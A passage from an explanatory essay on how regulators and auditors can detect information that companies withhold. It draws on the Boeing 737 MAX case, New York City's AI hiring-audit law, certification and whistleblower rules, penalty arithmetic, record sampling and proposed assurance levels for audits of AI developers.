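The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed not to prosecute if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine. It also had to report any evidence or allegation that its employees had defrauded a government agency. Prosecutors didn't require an independent monitor, partly because other Boeing staff had told the airworthiness group about MCAS.

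In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had violated the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025. Boeing instead agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, including a second fine of $243.6 million, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he thought he had no authority to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. In May it declined to rehear the families' appeals, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

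Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that operates critical flight controls without a command from the crew, and to report later discoveries or design changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The description fits MCAS closely, so Boeing would find it harder to argue that the change was unimportant. But the Act caps a manufacturer's civil penalty at $1 million for each knowing violation, and Boeing had estimated that avoiding simulator training would save it $243.6 million.

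### When silence proves nothing

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates. An independent auditor must check each tool every year for differences in how it treats the sexes and racial groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates it uses the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

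They couldn't conclude that the other 373 employers should have published an audit. Some may not have used an automated tool. Others may have decided that theirs was exempt, because the law covers a tool only if its output is decisive, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human judgment. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each described its hiring process. An employer might also have done the audit but kept it private because it disliked the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that complied but not the ones that didn't.

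Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the less successful group's selection rate was more than 80 percent of the more successful group's. American regulators often look more closely at lower ratios. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse ratios may have published nothing. Those employers had a reason not to publish, because a bad audit could help somebody sue for discrimination, while the penalty for a single continuing violation of the law is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

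The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. These figures cover only companies that had published something.

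Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints. The agency said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because job candidates can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists.

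The city could remove much of this ambiguity by making every large employer declare whether it uses a covered tool and, if not, why not. A false declaration would be easier to punish than silence. An AI law could likewise require a developer with no reportable incidents in a quarter to say so.

### Making somebody sign

Company law already uses declarations of this kind. Under section 418 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, the directors' report of an audited company must state that, so far as each director is aware, the auditor knows all the information needed for the audit, and that each director has taken every step they should have to find such information and make sure the auditor has it. A director can go to prison for up to two years if they know the statement is false, or are reckless about whether it is, and don't take reasonable steps to stop the report.

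The second statement makes ignorance a weaker excuse. In the invented case, a director who had never heard of the two-page note could honestly make the first statement, but he would have trouble making the second if nobody had asked the safety teams about failed tests.

International Standard on Auditing 580 also requires auditors to get a letter from the company's managers confirming that they have provided all relevant information and recorded all transactions. If the managers refuse, or the auditor seriously doubts their integrity, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts. Under the standard, these letters aren't sufficient evidence by themselves. OpenAI's answers to METR's assurance checklist were evidence of this kind.

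In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They must also certify that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud by managers. Wilfully certifying a false report carries up to 20 years in prison. But the first chief executive tried under this provision, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, blamed his subordinates. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

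Many companies now have junior managers sign similar statements for their superiors. That would suit an AI developer, where the head of a safety team knows more about failed tests than the chief executive does. The wording matters too, because a Boeing executive could have honestly certified that the company had told the FAA about the change to MCAS. A certificate that named the training group and required the technical pilots' signatures would have worked better.

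### Employees who know what is missing

An employee who knows about a missing document can tell the overseer where it is. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 17 percent and auditors 10 percent. The figures cover only frauds that came to light, but they suggest that auditors alone would miss many cases.

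California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. It covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside auditors aren't included, so an engineer who gave the note to an embedded evaluator might have no protection under this provision. This gap looks more serious since the dismissals at OpenAI.

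Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Thirty percent of California's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, which may not persuade a senior employee of an AI company to risk their career.

This check works only if someone knows both the fact and that the overseer doesn't have it. Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS did, but most of them probably didn't know what the pilots had told the training group. An AI developer could address this with little effort by letting its technical staff read what it sends to overseers, so they can notice what is missing.

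### How large a penalty has to be

A company that thinks only about money will disclose bad news if the chance that an overseer detects the omission, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what the company gains by keeping quiet:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from silence

Boeing's 2021 fine equalled its estimated saving on simulator training, because prosecutors used that saving as the base and applied the lowest multiplier in the sentencing guidelines. A fine of that size only cancels the saving, so it can't make withholding information unprofitable even if the company is certain to be caught. Adding the second fine brings the total to $487.2 million, twice the saving, which would deter a company only if it thought it was more likely than not to be caught.

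If the whole $2.51 billion from 2021 is counted, a chance of about 10 percent would have been enough. But most of that money was compensation for losses that followed the crashes. A company that conceals a dangerous fault owes no such compensation if no disaster follows. A law meant to bring out warnings before a disaster therefore needs a substantial penalty for the omission itself. California's maximum of $1 million is less than one day's revenue for a developer just large enough to face it.

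The formula also assumes that the company acts as one person. Forkner wrote in 2014 that he would be blamed if Boeing lost the cheaper training level, a loss he thought would cost the company "tens of millions of dollars". An employee who reports a problem may suffer for it the same week, while a corporate fine comes years later and is paid by shareholders. Personal signatures and whistleblower protection help because they change what the individual stands to lose.

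Very large penalties can discourage a company from reporting an old omission it discovers. Suppose it faces a $50 million fine and thinks the chance of being found out is 10 percent. Its expected cost is $5 million, so it might accept an offer to confess and pay $2 million. The thousands of late chemical reports that EPA received followed an offer of this sort. But if companies came to expect regular offers, they would have less reason to report on time.

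None of this deters people who don't realise they are leaving something out. Better detection helps more because it can find honest mistakes as well as lies.

### Why the auditor needs a full index

Suppose a developer has 10,000 test records and hands over all but 50. The auditor has an index of all 10,000, picks 200 entries at random and asks to see those records. Each pick has a 0.5 percent chance of landing on a missing record, so the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent, and very slightly higher if no entry is picked twice. Picking 600 entries would raise it to about 95 percent.

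Now suppose the auditor picks from the 9,950 records that the developer handed over. The auditor could read all of them and find none of the 50 that the developer removed. New York City's review of 32 published audits had the same limitation.

Financial auditors can check whether recorded debts are real by starting with the accounts and looking for the invoices. To find unrecorded debts, they start with records outside the accounts, such as delivery notes or payments made after the year end, and check whether the accounts include the matching debts. An AI auditor similarly needs a record that the people choosing the disclosures didn't write. The system that schedules jobs on the company's computers could supply one, because it logs a test whether or not anyone later wants to report it.

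Random sampling is good at finding a pattern of omissions but is likely to miss a single important document. If the two-page note were the only record missing from the 10,000, a sample of 200 would have a 2 percent chance of including it. An auditor could improve the odds by sampling more heavily from failed tests or from tests run just before a change in training.

Brundage and colleagues also propose compute accounting, or tracking how a company uses its computing power. For example, if a developer's chips ran for 10 million hours in a quarter and the disclosed work accounts for only 9 million, the auditor can ask about the rest. This could expose a large hidden training run. It would probably miss a test of one checkpoint, which might take only a few hundred hours, too few to notice in the totals. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the accounting is technically hard, and that less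 thorough audits will probably have to trust a company's figures.

If a company refuses without good reason to show an auditor a record listed in the index, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already may. Otherwise a developer could avoid a bad finding by withholding the evidence for it.

### How far an auditor relies on the company's word

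In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. The levels also work as a scale of how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates below as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could still miss |
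|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Undisclosed training runs and long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
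| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, the auditor tests one system and accepts written statements about much of the rest. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and reads decision records, so it can catch a company that reports only its best results. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has some features of the second level but is narrower.

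The third level is the first designed to catch most concealment. The auditor can examine any system or decision, interview all relevant staff and read internal messages about safety. With equivalent access, an auditor of Boeing could have read the exchange between the two pilots. The fourth level assumes a well-funded company that is trying to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms control treaty. It includes surprise inspections, several independent teams and destructive testing of sample chips to check for tampering.

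Brundage and colleagues said that neither of the top two levels was technically or organisationally feasible yet. Much of the technology is immature. The third level needs cryptographic records that can prove how a company trained a model, and software that detects undisclosed changes. The fourth needs logs across the company's whole infrastructure that reveal any tampering. One existing system lets a company and an evaluator work together without exposing their secrets to each other, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

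The organisational obstacles are just as large. At the third level, someone other than the developer must pay the auditors, and an oversight body must receive the full reports and be able to inspect the audit. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. Many of them work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, so they have an interest in that investment.

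Better technology would close only some of the gaps. A cryptographic record can prove that a training run took place on particular chips, but it can't reveal a spoken warning from one engineer to another. Brundage and colleagues still include interviews with staff and rewards for whistleblowers even at the fourth level.
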